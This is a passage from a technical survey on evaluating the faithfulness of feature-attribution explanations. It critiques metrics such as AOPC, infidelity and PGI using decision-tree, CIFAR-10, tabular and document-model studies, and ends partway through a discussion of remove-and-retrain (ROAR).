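AOPC cannot reach 1 on these images. It averages drops in the tree's score, which is always a training label or an average of training labels, so no drop can exceed 0.92. For an image with a score of 0.4, AOPC stays below 0.4 even if removing the first patch brings the score to zero. The maximum AOPC also differs between models, as it did for Edin and colleagues' two linear models. We can't tell whether 0.22 is poor or nearly optimal without knowing the highest AOPC that any ordering of the pixels could achieve on the same images. AOPC and faithfulness correlation also have different maxima, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.79 doesn't show that the two metrics lack consensus, as the study suggests it does.

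Infidelity has a different problem because it requires attributions in units of score per unit of pixel brightness, and impurity weights are not in those units. There is therefore no reason to expect the changes they predict to match the actual changes in score. The path explanations had an average infidelity of 5.99 on black backgrounds and 86.3 million on textures. Infidelity is an average squared error and the actual change is at most 0.92, so an attribution of zero for every pixel, which predicts no change, has an infidelity of at most 0.84. The much larger errors of the path explanations can only come from their predicted changes.

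Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Directed Prediction Change* that random sampling adds uncertainty to infidelity, but sampling noise could not produce values in the millions when the score is confined to such a narrow range. A few images dominate the mean on textures, and the largest value, 47.8 billion, accounts for more than a quarter of it. The study's standard deviation for this case, 11 billion, must be a mistake, because that mean and maximum limit it to about 2 billion.

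### Impurity as a measure of contribution

The two correlation metrics ignore scale and can reach 1, so their results should count for more. The faithfulness estimate equals 1 whenever the attributions are the drops in score from removing each feature alone, even if the features interact, provided the drops are not all equal. Its average of 0.78 therefore means that the impurity weights are not perfectly correlated with those drops. The dispute is over whether the weights or the drops describe the pixel's contribution to this image.

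Impurity is a poor candidate because it describes how a comparison sorts the training images, and a comparison can sort them well without changing a particular image's score much. Because the weights are absolute values, a comparison that lowers the score counts the same as one that raises it. Gini impurity also requires classes, but these trees predict a number. The follow-up study tuned its regression tree over several splitting criteria, including squared error and absolute error but not Gini.

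The baseline matters too. If a pixel on the path is already black in the image, it still gets a positive weight for its part in the path, but painting it black changes nothing, so its drop is zero. In an image with a black background, this could happen to many of the pixels on the path.

The AND bank refuses applicants who have both high debt and a short credit history, while the OR bank refuses those who have at least one of these problems. These two banks show how far the weights can depart from the features' roles. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the training data and the applicant being explained again has both problems. A tree can represent either bank's rule by testing debt first or credit history first, and the order does not change any applicant's score.

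| Bank and first comparison | Weight of debt | Weight of credit history | Drop without debt | Drop without short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, debt first | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, history first | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| OR, debt first | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR, history first | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

At the AND bank, one applicant in four is refused, so the impurity at the first node is $1 - (1/4)^2 - (3/4)^2 = 0.375$. Half of the applicants with high debt are refused, which raises the impurity to 0.5 at the second node, and at the leaf it is 0. Debt therefore gets a weight of 0.125, the size of the first change, and credit history gets 0.5, the size of the second. The two features have identical roles in the rule, but credit history gets four times the weight because the tree compares it second. At the OR bank, the path ends after the first comparison, so the feature compared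 there gets all the weight.

These weights therefore describe how someone arranged the comparisons. Metrics that use only inputs and scores cannot detect that arrangement, and an auditor who wants to know how the bank's decisions depend on debt has no reason to care about it.

Even without the weights, the path identifies a set of features that is enough to maintain the score. If those features keep their values, the input reaches the same leaf whatever happens to the others. A rationale consisting of the whole path therefore has a sufficiency of exactly 0, the ideal value, for any tree and any replacement. But all four metrics in the study remove or disturb features and compare the change in score with the attribution or its ranking. None tests whether the path is enough to maintain the score, the only property that reading the tree guarantees.

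### Black and textured backgrounds

The second tree learned from different images, so the two experiments differed in the trees' paths and impurity weights as well as in how strange the altered images were. The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is therefore not strong evidence that artificial inputs distort the metrics.

Painting pixels black also changes nearly all of them on a textured background but leaves many unchanged on a black one. A tree's score depends only on the pixels it compares, so a black patch can change the score only if it moves one of those pixels across a threshold, which can happen at many more nodes on textures. The metrics could therefore differ between the two sets even if every altered image looked ordinary. A cleaner experiment would use the same tree and images throughout and change only the replacement value.

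Miró-Nicolau and colleagues raise another difficulty with removal that does not depend on their ground truth. Many classifiers have a class for everything that fits nowhere else, such as "no disease found". When parts of an image in that class are removed, the classifier usually still assigns it to the same class with high confidence. The score barely changes whichever pixels are removed, so a removal metric gives little evidence about which pixels mattered. The researchers think this makes the metrics especially doubtful in medicine, where many tasks have only two classes.

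### A faulty metric or no perfect attribution

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their results to mean that the metrics are wrong. The results could also mean that a model with interactions has no single perfect attribution for a metric to detect. Each leaf of a decision tree is an AND of all the comparisons on its path, and the tuned tree in the follow-up study had 64,337 nodes and a maximum depth of 3,064.

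Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove a result that helps show how much an additive description of such a model can miss. They turn an explanation into a predictor by reading off each feature's effect and adding the effects up. If the features are independent, the best such predictor $\hat f_{\text{add}}$ is the sum of the model's partial dependence curves, which plot the average score with one feature held at each of its values. The share of the variance in the model's score $\hat f$ that it captures is

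$$R^2_{\text{add}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X) - \hat f_{\text{add}}(X))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(X)\big)},$$

and everything else comes from interactions. For an AND of $d$ independent features, each present half the time, this works out at $d/(2^d - 1)$. The additive share is 67% for two features, 43% for three and 1% for ten.

The formula covers one leaf, and a whole tree can be closer to additive because its leaves together may approximate a sum. The theorem is also about curves that describe the model over all its inputs, rather than an attribution for one image, and it assumes independent inputs, which neighbouring pixels are not. On Selbæk and Hammer's 13 real datasets, explanations other than partial dependence beat the supposed ceiling in 48% of cases. The theoretical result makes an irreducible error plausible for deep trees, but does not show how large it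 was in the study.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but not equally well for every metric. Interactions can keep infidelity and faithfulness correlation from reaching a perfect value, but they can't explain the shortfalls in the faithfulness estimate and AOPC. The faithfulness estimate fell short because of the choice of weights, since using the single-feature drops as weights would have given 1. For AOPC, the cause is the choice of 1 as the target, which it would miss even on a linear model.

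A fixed pass mark is still unsafe, because an auditor who required a faithfulness correlation of 0.9 would reject many explanations that correctly list the comparisons the tree made. Selbæk and Hammer also found a fault in infidelity using a test that doesn't involve impurity weights. They shuffled the values along each feature's curve, which destroys the link between a feature's value and its effect, and infidelity failed to detect the damage.

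They also cite failures on transparent models as evidence that established metrics cannot rank explanations reliably. The tree study does not support this conclusion, because it tested the metrics on only one explanation per image. A metric whose best value is 0.22 could still always rank the better explanation first, and a metric that returned 1 for every explanation would have passed the test. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* added random noise as the missing control when it examined two metrics of stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Both metrics gave perfect results for explanations read from a tree, but failed to identify the noise as unstable.

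### Other ways of constructing a known explanation

Instead of a readable model, one can start from data with a known formula. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise and $X_2$ averages 2, and trained a neural network on 2,000 examples. The formula has no interactions, but it still does not fix a single correct attribution. Relative to a baseline of zero, $X_2$ contributes 2 on average. Relative to its own mean, it contributes nothing on average. Its gradient is about 1 for every example, whatever its value. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences in how they measure an effect, and they reject gradients as the ground truth for methods that divide up the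 output. A known formula has a further weakness as a test of faithfulness, since the network may not have learned it.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the true explanation from the trained model. They define a component's importance as the drop in score when only that component is removed. They start with FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial bird images assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Removing a wing reveals the background behind it, and the training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is a familiar kind of input. They extend the method to silhouettes, to time series traced from the silhouettes' outlines, and to tables, and report significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested.

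This design deals with artificial inputs much better than the tree study did, but it settles by definition how interactions count. At the OR bank, the true importance of both debt and credit history would be zero, and the Shapley values of ½ each would count as errors. The faithfulness estimate would agree perfectly with this ground truth because it uses the same removals to compute the same quantity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same limitation in tests of language models' written reasoning, where constructed faithfulness labels hold only relative to a particular task and intervention.

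For tables, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti lower each feature slightly instead of removing it. They divide the feature's range into 100 equal steps and define its importance as the change in score when its value drops by one step. This keeps the altered input inside the valid range and needs no outside baseline. But the change in score over such a small step is close to a gradient, so Koenen and Wright's objection applies. If a loan applicant's debt is far above the level at which the model refuses, lowering it by one step hardly changes the score, so debt would count as unimportant even if it was the only reason for the refusal.

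## How far different metrics rank explanation methods alike

Most studies of faithfulness metrics have no known correct explanation to compare against. Researchers instead apply several metrics to the same explanations and check whether the rankings match. A match does not prove that the metrics are valid, since they could share a fault. A mismatch is more informative, because if two metrics rank the same explanations in opposite orders, at least one is the wrong basis for choosing among them.

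Studies define agreement differently. Some test whether a single metric ranks the explanation methods the same way on every input. Others compare two metrics, which may rank the same method best on average over a dataset but differ on which inputs that method explains well.

### Consistency from one image to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. Tomsett and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain its output for every test photograph. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score back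 through the network layer by layer and never gives a pixel a negative attribution. The fourth method was a version of SHAP for neural networks.

They also added an edge detector, which marks where colour changes sharply. Its heatmaps look much like the others, but it doesn't use the network, so we would expect a faithfulness metric to rank it near the bottom.

The metrics were the faithfulness estimate and two forms of AOPC. The usual form removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the other removes the lowest-ranked first. For the second form, a lower value is better, because removing unimportant pixels should hardly change the score. Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, replacing each with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour. For the faithfulness estimate, they tested the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image.

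The study judged the metrics using three kinds of reliability from psychological testing, where several raters may give the same person a set of tests. Here the images correspond to the raters and the attribution methods to the tests.

- *Inter-rater reliability* is high if one metric puts the methods in the same order on every image.
- *Inter-method reliability* is high if the methods' values on one metric rise and fall together from image to image.
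- *Internal consistency* is high if different metrics, applied to the same method, rise and fall together from image to image.

The usual measure of inter-rater reliability is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would produce, and negative if they disagree systematically. With squared differences in rank as the measure of disagreement and this many images, alpha is practically the same as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two randomly drawn images. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

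| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, highest first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, highest first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, lowest first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

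No alpha comes near 0.65. The highest is 0.48, partly because the edge detector's rank varies less between images than the ranks of the real explanation methods. Without the edge detector, that value falls to 0.37. Replacing pixels with random colours more than halves alpha for AOPC when the highest-ranked pixels go first, perhaps because the colours add randomness. It raises alpha when the lowest-ranked pixels go first, an increase that Tomsett and colleagues found hard to explain.

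Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, apply the same test to a different group of metrics and explain why consistency is useful. If a metric ranks attribution methods the same way on nearly all the test images, it will probably rank them that way on the next image too, so one can choose a method once and keep it.

A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, however. If a metric were exactly right, but one method explained half the images better and a second method explained the other half better, alpha would be about 0. Something like this may have happened here, because the values of every metric depended on the class of the image. Heatmaps of frogs, for example, had better values than those of other classes on the faithfulness estimate and on AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels first, but worse values on AOPC with the lowest-ranked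 pixels first. When alpha is low, an auditor examining one refused applicant can't assume that the method with the best average is also the best for that applicant.

Inter-method reliability was higher for AOPC than for the faithfulness estimate. With the highest-ranked pixels removed first and the edge detector left out, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the faithfulness estimate. The higher correlations don't necessarily make AOPC a better metric, because they can arise when some images are more fragile than others. If an image's score drops sharply whichever pixels are removed, every method gets a high AOPC on it.

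The third test compares the metrics with each other. Each comparison has five correlations, one for each attribution method and one for the edge detector, and the table gives the lowest and highest. Unless stated otherwise, all comparisons use the mean colour, and AOPC is calculated with 100 pixels removed.

| Pair of metrics | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, highest first | 0.00 (SHAP) | 0.34 (sensitivity analysis) |
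| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, lowest first | −0.22 (deep Taylor) | −0.09 (SHAP, edge detector) |
| AOPC, highest first and lowest first | 0.11 (edge detector) | 0.77 (SHAP) |
| AOPC, highest first, mean and random colours | 0.57 (edge detector) | 0.77 (SHAP) |

Even changing only the replacement colour lowers the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.77. A low AOPC is good when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so the two forms of AOPC would correlate negatively if they agreed. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed the sign, which they do not mention, the 0.77 for SHAP means that the images it explains well by one form tend to be those it explains badly by the other. Images whose scores drop whichever pixels are removed would also produce this pattern. By the same reasoning, the small negative correlations in the second row indicate slight agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues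 present them as disagreement.

### An edge detector in first place

Averaged over all images, the metrics ranked the methods very differently. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input came top if they were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP came top if they were replaced with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the order was the same for both replacements. The edge detector, whose heatmap does not depend on the network, came top, deep Taylor decomposition also did well, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

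Tomsett and colleagues trace the result to two effects. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of plain colour, and painting part of such an area with the mean colour removes little that the classifier could use. Second, painting over the pixels along an edge with the mean colour only changes the edge's contrast and doesn't remove it. Edge-like heatmaps therefore score better with the mean colour when the lowest-ranked pixels are painted over first, and worse when the highest-ranked are. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored better with them when the highest-ranked pixels were painted over first.

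The second effect concerns negative attributions. Gradient times input and SHAP mark some pixels as evidence against the predicted class, and these are the first to go when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the score, but the score was a probability and was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images, so it had almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than a random ordering over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less.

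The edge detector's success could be deserved, since a network may really rely on edges and make little use of pixels far from them. The metric provides no way to tell whether this is so or whether the replacement colour makes the heatmap look better than it is. The faithfulness estimate ranked the edge detector last under both replacements, but the real methods did hardly any better, because every average was close to zero. A single pixel covers 0.1% of the image and its neighbours carry much the same information, so removing it alone may change the score by little more than noise.

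These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues describe them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. They had first tried to generate images with known explanations, but they could obtain such explanations only for very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. The decision-tree study's results may also fail to carry over to more complex models.

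### Shuffled explanations of a linear model

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, extended the question to tabular data. They used five datasets: German credit records, census records, sensor readings of human activity, word and character statistics for 4,601 emails (spambase), and a synthetic dataset with 24 numerical features. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a dense neural network with three layers.

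They explained both models with integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP. They ran each method with four baselines: the median of every feature, a sample of the training data, five examples from the opposite class, and the five nearest neighbours of the input. Random numbers served as a control, for a total of 13 kinds of explanation, each generated three times. For logistic regression, they added the true attributions, which are each feature's value times its coefficient.

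Three metrics ranked these explanations, including PGI and the area under an ablation curve. An ablation curve plots the model's performance on the dataset as features are perturbed in order of attribution. If the order is good, performance should fall early. The curve measures how well the model separates the two classes, whereas AOPC tracks the score of a single prediction.

The third metric is a topological distance that requires no perturbations. It treats a set of explanations as a cloud of points, cuts the cloud into overlapping slices by the model's prediction, groups nearby points within each slice, and links groups that share points. This produces a network whose branches and loops appear and disappear at particular values of the prediction. The *bottleneck distance* measures how much these values differ between two networks. Barr and colleagues rate each set of explanations by its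 average distance from all the others, with the smallest average rated best.

An explanation scores higher on this last metric if it resembles the other candidates, whether or not it is faithful. Barr and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If most of the candidates are bad, the winner will probably be bad too, and if there are only two candidates, they always tie.

Before comparing rankings, they ran a test in which they knew the right order, similar to the diagnosticity tests already applied to text models. They took the true explanations of the logistic regression on the synthetic data and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs. A sound metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only the ablation metric's did. The topological distance did not change until more than half the explanations had been shuffled, and PGI did not follow the shuffling consistently.

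For PGI, the algebra of a linear model explains the failure. Let the logit be a constant plus the sum of $c_i x_i$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the noise added to feature $i$, with the same distribution for every input. If $S$ is the set of the top $k$ features, the average size of the change in the logit is

$$g(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S} c_i\,\varepsilon_i\Big| .$$

The input $x$ does not appear in this formula. Shuffling gives each input the top-$k$ set of another input, so each set occurs as often as before and the average of $g$ over the dataset stays the same. Barr and colleagues measured the change in probability, which also depends on how close an input is to the boundary between the classes. Their value could therefore change, but there was no reason to expect it to fall steadily. With this kind of noise, PGI can show which features a linear model is sensitive to in general,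 but it hardly tests whether an explanation belongs to one applicant or another.

### Disagreement without interactions

Barr and colleagues then computed rank correlations between the three metrics for every dataset and both kinds of model. They found little consensus for either kind with any of the three correlation coefficients they used. If metrics disagree on logistic regression, feature interactions cannot be the whole cause, because features do not interact in its logit and the sigmoid preserves the order of the drops.

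The shuffling test is better evidence that the metrics disagree than the correlations are. SHAP and integrated gradients agree on additive models when they share a baseline. So if Barr and colleagues explained the logit, the 12 combinations of method and baseline for logistic regression gave only about four different explanations, and the order within each group of nearly identical explanations is arbitrary. That could partly explain the low correlations. In the shuffling test, the explanations did differ, and the metrics still did not respond alike.

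The metrics also agree more about the best explanations than the full rankings suggest. In Barr and colleagues' list of the top three explanations for each dataset, PGI and the ablation metric rank the same three in the same order on all five datasets, although Barr and colleagues see no consistent agreement among the metrics. The topological distance shares only 4 of its 15 top-three explanations with the other two metrics, close to the average of 3.75 expected from random picks among the 12 combinations.

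Barr and colleagues report discrepancies between PGI and the ablation metric in the correlations. If both results are right, the discrepancies must come from lower in the rankings and would matter little to someone who only wants the best explanation. The baseline also seems to affect the outcome more than the method does. Explanations with the opposite-class baseline take 11 of the 15 places in the list under each metric, while all three methods appear among the winners.

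### Settings that change the winner

PGI depends on $k$, the number of top-ranked features to disturb, and no theory determines its value. On spambase, which has 57 features, Barr and colleagues varied $k$ for the dense network and compared random attributions with integrated gradients under the four baselines.

| Number of features disturbed | Baseline with the highest PGI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | Opposite class |
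| 12 to 41 | Training data |
| 42 and above | Median of each feature |

The median baseline ranked below random attributions at the value of $k$ singled out for comparison, but ranked first when $k$ was large enough. These results are compatible because $k$, the number of features disturbed, changes what PGI tests. With 5 features disturbed, PGI tests whether an explanation ranks sensitive features at the very top. With 50 disturbed, nearly every explanation includes the sensitive features somewhere, so the result depends on which seven features each one leaves out.

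The order of the baselines changed again when Barr and colleagues replaced random noise with values drawn from the data. Categories such as occupation are harder to disturb consistently with numbers, because they have to flip to a different value and there is no obvious way to tell how much noise in a number is equivalent to a 30% chance of flipping. Software also often splits a category into many yes-or-no columns. When Barr and colleagues disturbed these columns separately, the ablation curve did not fall steadily as it should. Treating each category as a single feature brought the curve closer to the expected shape.

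This also happens with metrics other than PGI. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that switching between two common ways of replacing pixels can move an attribution method from last place to first.

MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), tests a metric's reliability directly. The metric's results should stay almost the same when the input or model changes slightly, but should change when either changes drastically. The second requirement rules out a metric that returns the same number for everything, which would pass the first. However, Shanklin and colleagues point out that reliability tests do not establish that a metric measures the right quantity for the purpose.

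### Closer agreement on document models

More recent results show more agreement. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 attribution methods to four models that process documents such as forms, receipts and reports. They used eight datasets, with tasks that included classifying documents, labelling the words in them, and answering questions about them. Nine of their 17 metrics measure faithfulness. For each pair of these nine, they computed the Spearman correlation between the metrics' rankings across all datasets, models and attribution methods.

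Five metrics correlated strongly with one another: AOPC, the faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency, and the area between the perturbation curves for removing the highest-ranked features first and removing the lowest-ranked first. Sensitivity-N, the test of random subsets that Ancona and colleagues used, correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity correlation, which compares the size of the attributions with the size of the model's response, correlated only weakly with the faithfulness estimate. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other metrics.

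Monotonicity and infidelity failed because they hardly distinguished between the attribution methods. Monotonicity is 1 if the score moves in only one direction as one changes the features in order, and 0 otherwise. A single small reversal makes it 0, and most score curves have one, so nearly all the methods got the same value. Infidelity was also almost identical across the methods, except for two based on the model's attention weights.

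A possible reason for the result on infidelity is scale. If a method's attributions are so small that the changes they predict are negligible, then

$$\text{Infidelity} \approx \mathbb{E}_I\big[(s(x)-s(x-I))^2\big],$$

which does not depend on the explanation. Saifullah and colleagues do not give a cause, but they consider both metrics unsuitable for this setting. A zero correlation of this kind is no evidence that infidelity tests a different claim about these models, even though it does so in Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example.

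Several differences in design could explain why the other metrics agreed so much better here than in the CIFAR-10 study. Saifullah and colleagues ranked methods by their averages over a dataset, which smooths out the variation between inputs that Tomsett and colleagues measured. Saifullah and colleagues also used whole words and patches of the page as features, so each removal took away a substantial part of the input. Finally, they compared 13 methods, some of which did badly almost everywhere, and metrics are more likely to agree when methods differ widely in quality.

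Saifullah and colleagues also used the same baselines and the same grouping of features for every metric that needed them, and for the attribution methods. Metrics that make the same replacements will agree more, and will also share any error that those replacements introduce. To choose the baseline for each type of input, they tried several on randomly chosen features and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that all baselines remove information, so a larger loss probably comes from out-of-distribution inputs. However, this rule would also favour a baseline that removes little information.

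Shared settings also affect which methods do well. Occlusion and feature ablation, which replace features and record how the score changes, scored far higher than the other methods on the faithfulness estimate. That metric relies on the same kind of score changes, so it compares these methods with something very close to their own output. Their lead is therefore little evidence about the other claims an explanation might make.

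*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) supports the suspicion that metrics agree when they work alike. On image datasets, metrics that remove or add pixels step by step tended to produce similar rankings, and so did those that correlate attributions with the model's output. A study that uses only metrics with similar mechanisms can therefore appear to show a consensus. On documents, AOPC and faithfulness correlation agreed even though only AOPC works step by step, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing.

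Saifullah and colleagues tested for differences between the attribution methods on each metric and found that many with quite different average ranks were statistically indistinguishable. They recommend comparing methods on several datasets and models before preferring one. Whether 20, 40 or 60% of the features were removed made almost no difference to how sensitivity-N and faithfulness correlation each ranked the methods, in contrast to the effect of $k$ on spambase.

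### Reporting several metrics

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of attribution methods to use several metrics, because any single one could mislead. Sarpong and Commey agree, and recommend using diverse metrics and reporting any disagreements among them. But their own checklist requires only one metric of faithfulness and one of stability. Its example entry for a credit-risk model gives an infidelity of 0.012 as the only measure of faithfulness, without indicating whether that value is good.

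The edge detector's scores best support this advice. Anyone using only AOPC with the lowest-ranked pixels first would have concluded that the edge detector explained the network better than SHAP did. The other two metrics ranked it low, which was a reason to look for the fault.

An average would have hidden the same fault by giving the edge detector a middling rank. Averaging metrics also has a more general problem, which follows from Shanklin and colleagues' account although they do not discuss averaging. When metrics test different claims, their average depends on how many metrics of each kind are included. In the four-feature example, $\phi^I$ ranks first on infidelity, $\phi^S$ on sufficiency and $\phi^C$ on comprehensiveness. The table shows the average ranks of these three attributions, where 1 is best, for three collections of metrics.

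| Metrics included | $\phi^I$ | $\phi^S$ | $\phi^C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness | 2.33 | **1.67** | 2.00 |
| The same, plus two that rank like comprehensiveness | 2.60 | 1.80 | **1.60** |
| The same three, plus three that rank like infidelity | **1.67** | 1.83 | 2.50 |

Any of the three attributions can have the best average without any change to the model or the explanations. Real collections of metrics are just as uneven, since researchers have proposed many variants of removing the top-ranked features but few other kinds of metric. Saifullah and colleagues average the ranks over their faithfulness metrics to name the best methods, and they are more confident in the results when the metrics agree. But five metrics that use the same baselines and feature groups don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

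Averaging scores makes sense when they estimate the same quantity, as with repeated draws of noise for PGI. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging a method's rank over many settings of one metric, so that nobody can pick the setting that favours their preferred method. This works if the settings are only details of the measurement. But when the baseline is part of what the explanation means, averaging over baselines combines results that measure different things.

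Metrics are therefore most useful when several are compared side by side. If one explanation beats another on all of them, there is no need to decide which metric matters most, although the metrics may share a fault. Disagreement between metrics can also be informative. For example, a rationale with good comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency contains features that mattered but could not have produced the output alone. Anyone who must choose a single explanation then has to decide which of the two properties matters more, and should do so before seeing which explanation scores better on each metric.

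## How removing pixels distorts the measurement in image classifiers

Several metrics can agree on an explanation and all be wrong if they share a fault. For image classifiers, the most likely shared fault is the way the metrics remove pixels. If blanking pixels lowers the classifier's score, the pixels may have mattered to the prediction, or the score may have fallen because the altered image is unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

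Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and it classified 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs altered the same way, and its accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information a classifier needs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen photographs altered this way.

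*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also uses random deletions to show this problem. Scattered deletions leave isolated pixels, and this isolation lowers a network's performance further than the loss of information alone would.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which makes the altered pictures familiar to the network that has to classify them. It has four steps:

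1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time to average out chance differences.

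A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues applied this test to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. Testing 18 kinds of attribution required 540 altered datasets. They used a random ordering of the pixels and an edge detector as controls.

The basic methods were gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network). All three did worse than the random ordering at every fraction of pixels removed, on all three collections, and no better than the edge detector. Without retraining, they had appeared to work.

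SmoothGrad, which averages a method's attributions over 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. But squaring the 15 attributions before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced results far better than random. Squaring without the noisy copies made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement.

### The retrained network is a different model

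ROAR evaluates explanations of one network by training others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

The last possibility is a serious problem for measuring faithfulness. Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's debt but not the monthly repayments, which carry almost the same information. An attribution that ranks debt first is then correct. But a model retrained without debt will learn to use the repayments, so its accuracy will hardly change and the attribution will score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last of the redundant features is removed. That drop would show that the features were redundant, but not which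 of them the original model used.

A similar problem affects the artificial data with which they validated ROAR. Each example has 16 features, generated from

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features are informative. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

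However, all 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and the model can use the uninformative ones to cancel it. With enough data, the least-squares weight of feature $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i - \lambda d_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + 0.01},$$

which is generally not zero even where $a_i$ is. The original model therefore does depend on the 12 features, and its accuracy falls because the noise no longer cancels. The retrained model can do without them, since four features are enough to cancel the noise in another way. In this example ROAR finds the features that the task requires, whereas an auditor wants to know which ones the model uses.

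ROAR also can't evaluate an individual explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR tests which variables are important to a model's accuracy, rather than to any specific prediction. An auditor could use it to choose an explanation method, but not to check one applicant's explanation.

### When the shape of the removed region reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a second confound, which retraining makes worse. For example, a classifier might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so removing them leaves a grey patch where the object was. A retrained network can use the patch's position to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution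 gets a poor ROAR score.

To analyse this, Rong and colleagues use *mutual information*, written $I$, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It limits how accurate a classifier can be. With two equally likely classes, for example, half a bit of information about the class allows a best possible accuracy between 75% and 89%. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (a map of which pixels were removed) and $x'$ the picture after something has filled the gaps. Then

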